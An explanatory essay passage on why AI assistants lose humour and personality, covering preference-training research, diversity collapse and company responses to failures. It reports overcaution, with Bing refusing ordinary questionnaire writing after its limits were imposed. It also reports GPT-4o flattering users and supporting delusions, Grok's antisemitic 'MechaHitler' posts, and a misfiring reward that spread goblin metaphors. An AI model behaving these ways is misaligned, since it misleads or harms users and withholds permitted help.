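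How much raters reward length and formality depends on who they are. In MultiPref, experts rewarded length less (0.30 and 0.32 in two samples) than non-experts did (0.37 in both), while an AI rater, GPT-4 Turbo, rewarded it at 0.38. The AI rater also favored formal language most, at 0.17 compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for people. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may rate differently. Still, a company that replaces human raters with a model to save money may be training its assistant to sound stiffer than people would choose.

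### The liking for familiar text

Raters may also prefer an answer simply because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read. In their model, the reward has two main parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model)

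The base model has learned what text usually looks like, so the probability it assigns to an answer serves as a proxy for how familiar that answer is. If α is above zero, raters score answers higher for being conventional.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure familiarity and 0.65 using another, and both estimates were highly statistically significant.

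Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the old probability to a power γ = 1 + α/β. Any positive α therefore strengthens the model's existing preferences, even among equally good answers. If the three answers about ants were equally useful, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 would give γ = 6.7 and final probabilities of 97%, 3% and 0.2%. This combination is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per word-piece, a different scale from the one in the formula.

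The test held correctness constant but not clarity or organization, and clear answers are often predictable, so part of α may reflect good writing that raters were right to reward. But the argument holds as long as some of α is bias, and it applies well to humor. Most jokes about coffee are equally useful, or nearly so, which means a slight preference for the familiar can decide which one the model tells.

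### Asking for several jokes at once

The proposed remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model answers each kind of request in the most typical way, so a request for one joke gets the most typical joke. The typical answer to a request for a distribution is something close to the range of jokes the base model learned.

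*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives evidence of this narrowing. On prompts that should have produced an even spread of answers, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, that option was so probable that no randomness setting available to developers could have evened out the answers.

Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary prompt to request a short story beginning "Without a goodbye" three times. In all three stories, a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, one story was about an email from a childhood friend, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. Prompting this way increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 on an automatic measure.

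For jokes, though, most of the gain in variety comes from asking for more than one. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes requested one at a time averaged 1.83, those requested as a plain list of five averaged 2.93, and those requested with a probability for each averaged 3.01. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from it. Asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with a plain request and 87% when probabilities were requested too. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

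Whichever version works best, the results show that the model can still produce unusual jokes. Training has changed its default output. That matters little to a novelist willing to read five drafts, but most users ask once and read one answer.

### Twenty-five jokes and a river

In *ChatGPT Is Fun, but It Is Not Funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting repeatedly asked ChatGPT for jokes and found that it kept producing the same 25. They couldn't tell whether preference training caused the repetition, because ChatGPT's base model wasn't public and they couldn't compare the two.

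In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of sameness since then, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

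Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated parts of the study with 15 newer models and reanalyzed some of the original answers. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones they examined, while weaving appeared in only 3.3% of those original answers. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. These results correct the description, but they don't make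 the models look very original.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is close to 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be much more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs under one setting in the original study. The models do repeat themselves, with two to three times as many pairs above 0.8 as in this baseline, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

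Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and the models may just be reproducing that habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Jiang and colleagues also do not establish why models resemble one another. The cause could be that companies use similar raters, but shared training text or training on other models' output would have the same effect.

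### The narrowing that comes before the raters

Comparing copies of a model saved at successive stages of training gives a better idea of the cause. Before preference training, a model usually learns to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. It scored 45.4% before either stage, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, but supervised fine-tuning had already caused about 70% of the total loss.

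*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did the same for two versions of Olmo 3, a smaller open model, on 15 kinds of task. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
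| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think lost most of its variety in the first stage of training, when it learned from the answers of just two other models. Instruct learned from a wider mix and kept more of its variety until preference training. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from a copy of Think that had already been through the first stage. Even so, preference training reduced variety by 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct. How much it narrows a model seems to depend heavily on the data and on how much variety the model still has.

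Other research attributes more of the narrowing to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. But the same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's frequent use of a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 similar stories in its post-training data. That cliché therefore didn't depend on raters having conventional tastes.

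Karouzos and colleagues' results for fiction may explain why an assistant can sound fresh and still feel repetitive. The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, while the tuned models' 16 amounted to about 2.6. But the vocabulary of Think's stories became much more varied over the same training, so readers get new wording for much the same plot.

### How much of the narrowing is inevitable

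Some of the loss in variety is an intended result of the training. A base model's output varies partly because it makes mistakes and digresses, and few users would want that back. In Karouzos and colleagues' test, an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions of Olmo trained directly with reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference pairs, kept nearly all their variety in fiction but won only about half of their comparisons with the base model. On tasks with checkable answers, the share of the loss in variety that remained after removing wrong answers ranged from 38% on one set of programming problems to 83% on a test of following instructions.

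A narrow model also isn't necessarily bland. Any personality requires some narrowing, because an assistant has a lasting manner only if it answers similarly from day to day. Nothing in the formula favors plain answers. If an odd joke had the highest average reward, the model would tell it almost every time, and users would complain about the repetition. Goblin metaphors spread this way in OpenAI's models after training accidentally rewarded them. A model becomes bland when it narrows toward familiar, inoffensive answers. Whether that happens depends on the raters and on how the company uses their ratings.

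Averaging is probably the hardest of these choices to defend for humor, because people disagree so much about what is funny. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of several hundred answers to open-ended requests, and found that raters often split. Reward models matched people's average ratings less well on answers that divided the raters, and also on answers of about equal quality. According to the formula, at β = 0.1, an error of just a tenth of a point changes the odds between two answers by a factor of 2.7, so a reward model that slightly underrates one of two equally good jokes can make it much rarer.

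A larger β would soften such errors, but it would also keep more of the base model's faults. In practice, β alone doesn't determine the result, because the formula describes fully completed training and companies stop early. Olmo's reinforcement learning used no penalty, which in theory allows complete collapse onto the highest-scoring answers, yet variety changed by only 4 or 5 points. That stage rewarded checkable answers, many of which can tie for the top score, so training on matters of taste might behave differently.

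Researchers still disagree about whether a company must retrain a model to restore variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model answers are not enough, but they tested switching off its step-by-step reasoning, not asking for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the measured variety. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. A company could put such wording in its system prompt, so that users benefit without knowing about it. However, the number of distinct ideas did not reliably rise, and the study did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

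## How public failures lead companies to remove traits

Preference training changes an assistant's manner gradually, but a company can also remove a trait within days, usually because the trait produced an answer that spread online and embarrassed the company. The company typically wants to stop such answers at once, and the quickest fixes are broad, such as shortening conversations, returning to an older model or deleting an instruction. Harmless traits that depended on the same setting then disappear too.

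The broadest fix is to withdraw the assistant, as Microsoft did in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot it had released on Twitter. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), users baited Tay into praising Hitler in less than 24 hours. When a Microsoft chatbot next misbehaved, seven years later, the company kept the product and restricted its conversations.

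### Bing and the five-turn limit

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The chatbot's internal codename was Sydney, which some users got it to reveal. It could be touchy, and in one exchange reported by Fortune (2023), it told a user to apologize or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". When a New York Times reporter asked about its inner desires, it declared its love and wrote, "You're married, but you love me", according to *Bing Unbound*.

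In a February 15 post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft blamed conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or lead it to copy the user's tone. It also reported that 71% of ratings of Bing's answers were positive, and that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", which it had not fully foreseen.

Two days later Microsoft limited everyone to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day. It said its data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is a poor measure of how many people the 5-turn limit affected. A turn is a question and a reply, so 5 turns make 10 messages, and a conversation of 12 or 40 messages would have exceeded the limit without counting toward the 1%. The first figure uses a search engine's measure of success, finding an answer,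 which doesn't apply to someone who was chatting with Bing for fun.

The changes affected more than length. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported a ban on discussing Bing's own AI. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.*, found that Bing politely declined questions it would have answered a week earlier. Parmar (2023) found that it now refused to write questionnaires, which it had previously done well, and reported that many users thought its personality much weaker. When Parmar asked about the questionnaires, Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin replied that the refusal seemed to be "a side effect of concise responses – definitely not on purpose".

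Microsoft began to loosen the limit four days after imposing it. In a February 21 post, *The new Bing and Edge*, the company said it had acted because of "a handful of cases" and that many users wanted longer chats back. It raised the limits to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day, and by March 31 they were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). About a week after the February 21 post, Microsoft introduced a choice of tones, from Precise to Creative, and said it had corrected some behaviors that "unnecessarily constrained responses". Microsoft did not mention letting Bing talk about itself again in either announcement.

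### The GPT-4o update that flattered everyone

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind began when it released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT started to praise virtually any idea a user had and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that ChatGPT fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

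The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Pre-launch tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to trust the favorable results.

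By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version removes everything the update added, good or bad. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post quoted by Willison, but said they also had "some very good parts". Still, the immediate loss was small, because users got back a model they had used the week before.

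The longer-term changes matter more for later versions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It then added tests for sycophancy and decided that personality problems could block a launch even if users liked the new model. It also promised a choice of default personalities, because with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week "a single default can't capture every preference". This was the idea behind the later presets.

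### Grok and the instruction to be engaging

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler", recommended Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate" and made antisemitic remarks about a stranger's surname. NPR linked this to an instruction that xAI had added the weekend before, telling Grok "not [to] shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the instruction on July 8.

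xAI gave a different explanation. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that a code change late on July 7 had accidentally revived old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company had experimented with the prompt to find the lines responsible, and it blamed three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". Willison noticed that the line about giving offense was missing from the prompt history xAI published, so outsiders could not check this account.

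If xAI was right, part of the problem came from instructions that would be harmless in most conversations, such as matching the user's tone. Friendly assistants often do this, but on X some of the users whose tone Grok matched were neo-Nazis. Microsoft had also named tone matching as a cause of Bing's outbursts.

On July 15, xAI dealt with two remaining faults in its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI seemed to have removed both the permission to be politically incorrect and a line giving Grok a "fantastic" dry sense of humor. Neither fault involved humor. The deletion is a clear example of a company dropping a harmless trait while fixing something else, though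 it doesn't prove that Grok's answers became less funny.

The same repair encouraged Grok 4 to give its own opinions. The model had looked up Musk's views because it reasoned that an AI has none. According to Willison (2025), xAI told it to "provide your own reasoned perspective", whereas a company worried about embarrassment might have told it to decline questions about its opinions.

xAI soon restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect, at least on X. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI withdrew the permission, wrote new instructions on July 11 and restored an earlier prompt containing it on July 15. That seems to contradict the report about Grok 4, but both may be correct because xAI kept more than one prompt. The version quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*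 allowed politically incorrect claims only with empirical evidence, not anecdotes. This was a narrow fix that kept the trait but set a stricter condition for it.

Grok was still blunt in 2026. Attack of the Fanboy describes a comparison where users demanded a yes-or-no answer on whether Donald Trump is racist. Grok 4.20 answered "No", while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini called the issue nuanced. An xAI spokesperson used the contrast to promote Grok.

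### The goblins

The goblin metaphors that spread from ChatGPT's Nerdy preset harmed nobody, so OpenAI had time to look for the cause. The search began in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time. It has not published the starting rate, so "goblin" may still have been rare after the increase.

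With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and this time OpenAI traced them to the Nerdy preset. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. Some whimsy was to be expected, since the preset's prompt called for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. OpenAI also compared training answers to the same tasks with and without creatures, and found that the reward for Nerdy tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

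OpenAI had applied that reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread to other answers. OpenAI describes a loop that could explain how. The model was rewarded for playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so it mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to treat goblins as part of its ordinary style. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, though most of its mentions of frogs were appropriate.

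OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026, removed the reward for mentioning creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the preset. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction that OpenAI added to Codex as a stopgap. It bans mentions of six named kinds of creature "or other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Codex could still answer a programmer's question about whether ants farm fungi, but the instruction ruled out comparing tangled code to an ants' nest.

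Removing the faulty reward was a precise fix, but the other measures went further. People who had chosen Nerdy for its enthusiasm about science and philosophy lost the whole preset, although OpenAI doesn't say that goblins were the only reason for retiring it. The filter could also have discarded good jokes that mentioned a pigeon. OpenAI has not reported whether these measures made its models less playful, but it did publish a command that starts Codex without the ban.

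### The embarrassing answer and the missing joke

A company hears about an embarrassing answer from many sources. Several journalists contacted Willison (2025) about the GPT-4o update within days. After Grok's posts, Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. People later filed lawsuits over GPT-4o. But when an assistant leaves out a joke, users have nothing to share or complain about.

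The number of users makes the imbalance worse. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 got one joke a week, and one joke in ten million was offensive enough to make the news (both rates are invented), OpenAI would face 50 scandals a week. Removing all jokes would prevent them, but it would also remove 499,999,950 harmless jokes a week, and no one would report that loss.

Companies also respond to failures by adding permanent tests. OpenAI began testing for sycophancy before launches only after the April update. By November 2025 it was also publishing results for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with users who show signs of delusion or mania (Willison, 2025). Both tests check whether the model produces anything OpenAI's policies disallow, so a cold answer can pass as easily as a kind one. If a company keeps adding tests like these and has none for humor,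 it has more reason to make each new version cautious but no more reason to make it funny.

This asymmetry has limits. OpenAI does evaluate personality before a launch, and its staff talk to each new model to judge how it feels. Before a launch, the bias can even run in the opposite direction. The April update went out because users' approval was easy to count, while the harm of flattery was not. Companies can also see some losses, because users can report a missing function much more easily than a missing sense of humor. When Bing stopped writing questionnaires, Parmar knew exactly what was missing, and Parakhin promised to add questionnaire writing as a test case.

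### Which traits returned

Several traits that assistants lost after public failures later came back. Bing's long conversations returned because users asked for them, and Grok's political bluntness returned because xAI wanted it and could use it in marketing. ChatGPT's warmth, which was low in GPT-5.1, had mostly returned by GPT-5.3. The loss of a trait seems least likely to last when users can name what they miss or the company sees the trait as a selling point.

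However, removed traits often come back as options. Microsoft offered chattiness as the Creative tone, OpenAI offered several personalities as presets, and Codex users need to run a command to bring back the goblins. People who never open the settings still get the plainer default. Grok's bluntness and GPT-5.3's warmth returned to the default, so they are stronger evidence that the loss can be reversed.

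Timing may also make the losses feel more permanent than they are. Microsoft introduced the five-turn limit overnight and took six weeks to raise it to 20. If companies remove traits faster than they restore them, and new failures keep occurring, an assistant will usually be missing at least one trait, even if every trait eventually comes back.

These four cases are famous, so they can't show how often companies fix a failure without losing anything else. Few people have measured the losses directly. The best example of how to do it comes from The New York Times, which asked Grok 41 political questions under each of its successive system prompts to see what the instructions alone had changed. Repeating the test with requests for jokes could show whether deleting the line about dry humor made any difference.

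### Whether removing flattery made assistants cold

*Dullness and Disbelief* (2026) complains that measures against sycophancy have left assistants terse and cold. ChatGPT's history gives this some support. In tests by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-5.1, released about six months after the GPT-4o withdrawal, was terser, less friendly and less complimentary than GPT-4o. The tests can't show that OpenAI's measures against flattery caused the change, and GPT-5, released in between, was friendlier and more complimentary than GPT-4o.

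GPT-5.3 is evidence that a model can become friendlier without flattering users more. Both judges rated it friendlier than GPT-4o, yet it complimented users' questions about as often. Complimenting questions is only one kind of flattery, however. If GPT-5.1 was cold because of OpenAI's work on sycophancy, the problem was probably how the company did that work.

Defenders of these measures can point to the harm that flattery does. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, sycophantic answers made people less inclined to act considerately toward others. They still rated those answers as better, trusted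 the model more and were more willing to use it again.

That last result makes users' displeasure weak evidence that a company has removed too much. Someone who finds a new version cold may miss the old one's humor and kindness, or its habit of agreeing with everything, and may not be able to tell which. But the experiments tested uncritical approval, so they give no reason to remove jokes or shorten answers. They also measured people's intentions, not what they later did. Warmth is a harder case, because *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that it can make models more sycophantic.

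A more precise fix looks possible in principle. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research that found independent patterns in models' internal activity for agreeing with the user and flattering the user. A company might therefore be able to reduce one without changing the other, though the finding doesn't establish that either is separate from ordinary friendliness.

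The crude way to reduce sycophancy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted when the wording of a prompt leaned for or against a claim. Telling the models to avoid sycophancy reduced the shift only moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked much better. It brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence.

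*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can leave a model less able to change its answer when it should. A user who corrects such a model with a good argument may get the same answer again, and could reasonably call it cold even if its tone hadn't changed.

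## Commercial reasons for a plain default

Companies have also toned assistants down without a scandal to prompt them. An assistant that comes with every phone, or that a billion people use, has to suit people with opposite tastes, and many business customers would rather it never surprised them. It is hard to tell how much these reasons shape an assistant's manner, because much of the usual explanation is inference by commentators that no company has confirmed.

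### Siri before and after Apple

Siri first appeared in February 2010 as an iPhone app from a startup of 24 people. According to HuffPost, co-founder Dag Kittlaus and designer Harry Saddler developed its character much as novelists would, and gave it a "dry wit". Its vocabulary included the f-word, and it might answer a question about gyms with "Yeah, your grip feels weak."

Apple bought the company that April, for about $200 million according to Cult of Mac, and made Siri part of the iPhone in October 2011. By then Apple had removed the swearing. A plausible reason is that Siri now spoke its answers aloud, in several languages, to millions of people who hadn't gone looking for a rude app, though Apple isn't known to have said so. Steve Jobs reportedly loved Siri's snark, so Apple's leaders probably didn't make the change because they disliked jokes.

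Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, gives nearly the opposite account. Norman Winarsky, who co-founded the startup, recalled that the original team had settled on an occasional "light attitude" and that Apple wanted more edge. Both accounts could be true if Apple cut the swearing and added sharper comebacks. The evidence that Siri became less coarse is good, since Kittlaus helped write the original lines, but the evidence that it became less funny is weak.

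Apple also disconnected Siri from most of the 42 web services the startup had connected it to, and iPhone owners couldn't reserve a restaurant table through Siri until 2012. Some of the disappointment with Apple's version was therefore about what it could do.

### One manner for a billion people

OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that with more than 800 million users, the company was well past the point where one style could suit everyone. Some people want direct, neutral answers and others want empathy. A speaker on OpenAI's podcast about GPT-5.1 likewise said there was "no way that one model personality can service all those people". By August 2026, ChatGPT had a billion weekly users.

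OpenAI uses this argument to justify giving people choices. It can also support a plain default, though it doesn't directly imply one. Suppose 45% of users want a chatty, affectionate assistant, 45% want a terse one and 10% want something in between. Everyone will tolerate the middle style, but people leave if they get the opposite of what they want. A chatty or terse default would then lose 45% of users, while the middle style would lose none, even though it is the first choice of only 10%.

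The result depends on annoyed users leaving. If they only complained, the company could accept annoying half its users to delight the other half, especially if delighted users were more likely to pay.

The samples on OpenAI's help page show how much users' tastes can differ. In one, a user sees that someone read their message an hour ago and asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The Efficient preset replies, "You are assuming intent from silence." The default reassures the user that it's normal to start spiraling. Either answer could irritate someone who wanted the other.

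OpenAI calls its default personality neutral, but it still makes jokes. When asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, it predicts something more "adorably chaotic" than a Wimbledon champion. Its jokes are mild enough that few people would mind them.

### Businesses and coding agents

*What happened to ChatGPT-5?*, a Tom's Guide article, suggests that business customers made GPT-5 blander. It argues that as OpenAI sold GPT-5 for customer service, legal research and spreadsheets, demand for consistency may have pushed the model away from a playful tone. The article says OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

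OpenAI's published policies support the narrower claim that businesses want a model to stay the same. Under *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large customers can keep some older models for a limited time if their work depends on them. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, it let business and education customers keep using it in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, that access lasted until April 3, seven weeks longer than everyone else's, so in this case the demand for predictability kept the warmer model available for longer.

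A plain model is probably easier to build on, because a business can ask for a tone more easily than it can suppress a quirk it didn't expect. But output can be predictable without being plain, as when a shop wants its cheerful customer-service bot to stay cheerful. One speaker on OpenAI's podcast said that part of the art is to bring out a model's quirks "without breaking steerability", that is, without making the model harder to direct.

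The way people use ChatGPT gives some reason to doubt that business use determines its tone. Gizmodo, reporting on a study of that use, said programming made up just 4.2% of messages. About 47% of use was related to work in June 2024, and the share then shrank. But these figures count messages, and a company may listen more closely to the customers who bring in the most money.

Plainness is easiest to justify in a coding agent, which may take dozens of steps on one task and report on each. If an agent added a 20-word joke to each of 40 reports, the programmer would have 800 extra words to read, which would take more than three minutes. The programmer would also have to find any mention of a bug among the jokes. OpenAI already allows for this in its presets. A user who has selected the Friendly preset and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs gets ordinary code, and the Efficient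 preset's sample answers to requests for simple games have no introduction.

If one model serves both programmers and people who want to chat, the programmers' needs could make it duller for everyone. OpenAI moved toward a shared model in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its *Model Release Notes* say the model combined the coding skills of GPT-5.3-Codex with general reasoning and got work done with "less back and forth". OpenAI has since moved the other way. In August it tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and offered it only in ChatGPT's Chat mode, without changing the version in Codex and in Work, the mode for longer tasks. The *ChatGPT release notes* show the same division when GPT-6 reached Chat in October. Programmers' needs are therefore a weaker explanation for dull conversation than they were in the spring. They could still have some influence if the versions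 share much of their training, and the goblins did spread from a chat preset to a coding tool.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-6

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for everyone signed in to ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. It presented the change as a simplification, since one system would switch automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. Many users protested that they had lost a personality they liked. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, an interview with The Verge, Nick Turley of OpenAI said that not keeping GPT-4o available, at least for a while, "was a miss". He had also not expected people to feel so strongly about a model's personality.

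OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. People on the free plan had only GPT-5.

In mid-August OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" (quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*) because users had found it too formal. The update added small touches such as "Good question", which OpenAI distinguished from flattery, and OpenAI said its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. If Findeis and colleagues tested a version of GPT-5 with this update, that would help explain why it complimented users' questions more often than GPT-4o did.

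OpenAI kept adjusting the default's tone for the next year. The table lists the main changes as OpenAI or the press described them at the time.

| Date | Model | Described change in manner |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer and friendlier |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 | More conversational |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | More conversational, better at adapting its tone |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | More measured and grounded |
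| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 | Fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Fewer emojis and follow-up questions, less formatting |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | More natural in conversation, fewer long or bulleted answers |
| August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | More direct, with less unneeded detail |

OpenAI made GPT-5.2 more conversational in January and more measured 19 days later, so it did not steadily make ChatGPT plainer. OpenAI's announcements also don't measure how its models behave. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that the company described GPT-5.1 as warmer, but Findeis and colleagues found the model less friendly than GPT-5, at least without ChatGPT's system prompt.

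From March 2026 on, most of the changes removed habits that many users disliked. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) described GPT-5.5 Instant as giving the same information without the clutter. OpenAI still seems to have expected some objections. It let paying users keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), which noted that even subtle changes in tone can set off a backlash.

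OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives an example of what the August update removed. A user in San Francisco asks about cycling to the beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant answers with a list covering rain, wind and temperature, then mentions coastal mist, clammy cotton and rip currents. GPT-5.6 Sol replies that the rider will probably stay dry but will face a headwind. The new answer is more useful to someone about to leave the office, but it gives users less to grow fond of.

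OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would be about 800,000 people if the total was roughly 800 million. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so its share among people with access was higher than 0.1%. TechRadar reported in March that the anger had never fully faded.

GPT-6 became the model in Chat on October 7. OpenAI's launch notes describe diagrams, calculators and answers that begin sooner, but don't mention a change of tone.

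### ChatGPT swears, and Claude objects

In August 2026 users began to report that ChatGPT was swearing more. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a chat about a Netflix series in which ChatGPT used the f-word first, although the writer, Graham Barlow, had already said things like "God damn". Colleagues had noticed the same thing. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, relaying Business Insider, mentions a recipe with an expletive in the line about sliced green onions.

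The cause is unclear, and OpenAI declined to comment. Barlow suspected the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which the company had updated that week. The Model Spec treats avoiding profanity as a guideline that context can override. But OpenAI's summary of the update doesn't mention swearing, and publishing a document doesn't by itself change a model. Business Insider's suggestion fits the timing better, since the swearing increased at about the time GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 as the default for free users. Some users thought ChatGPT was copying their own language, which could also explain why others saw no swearing.

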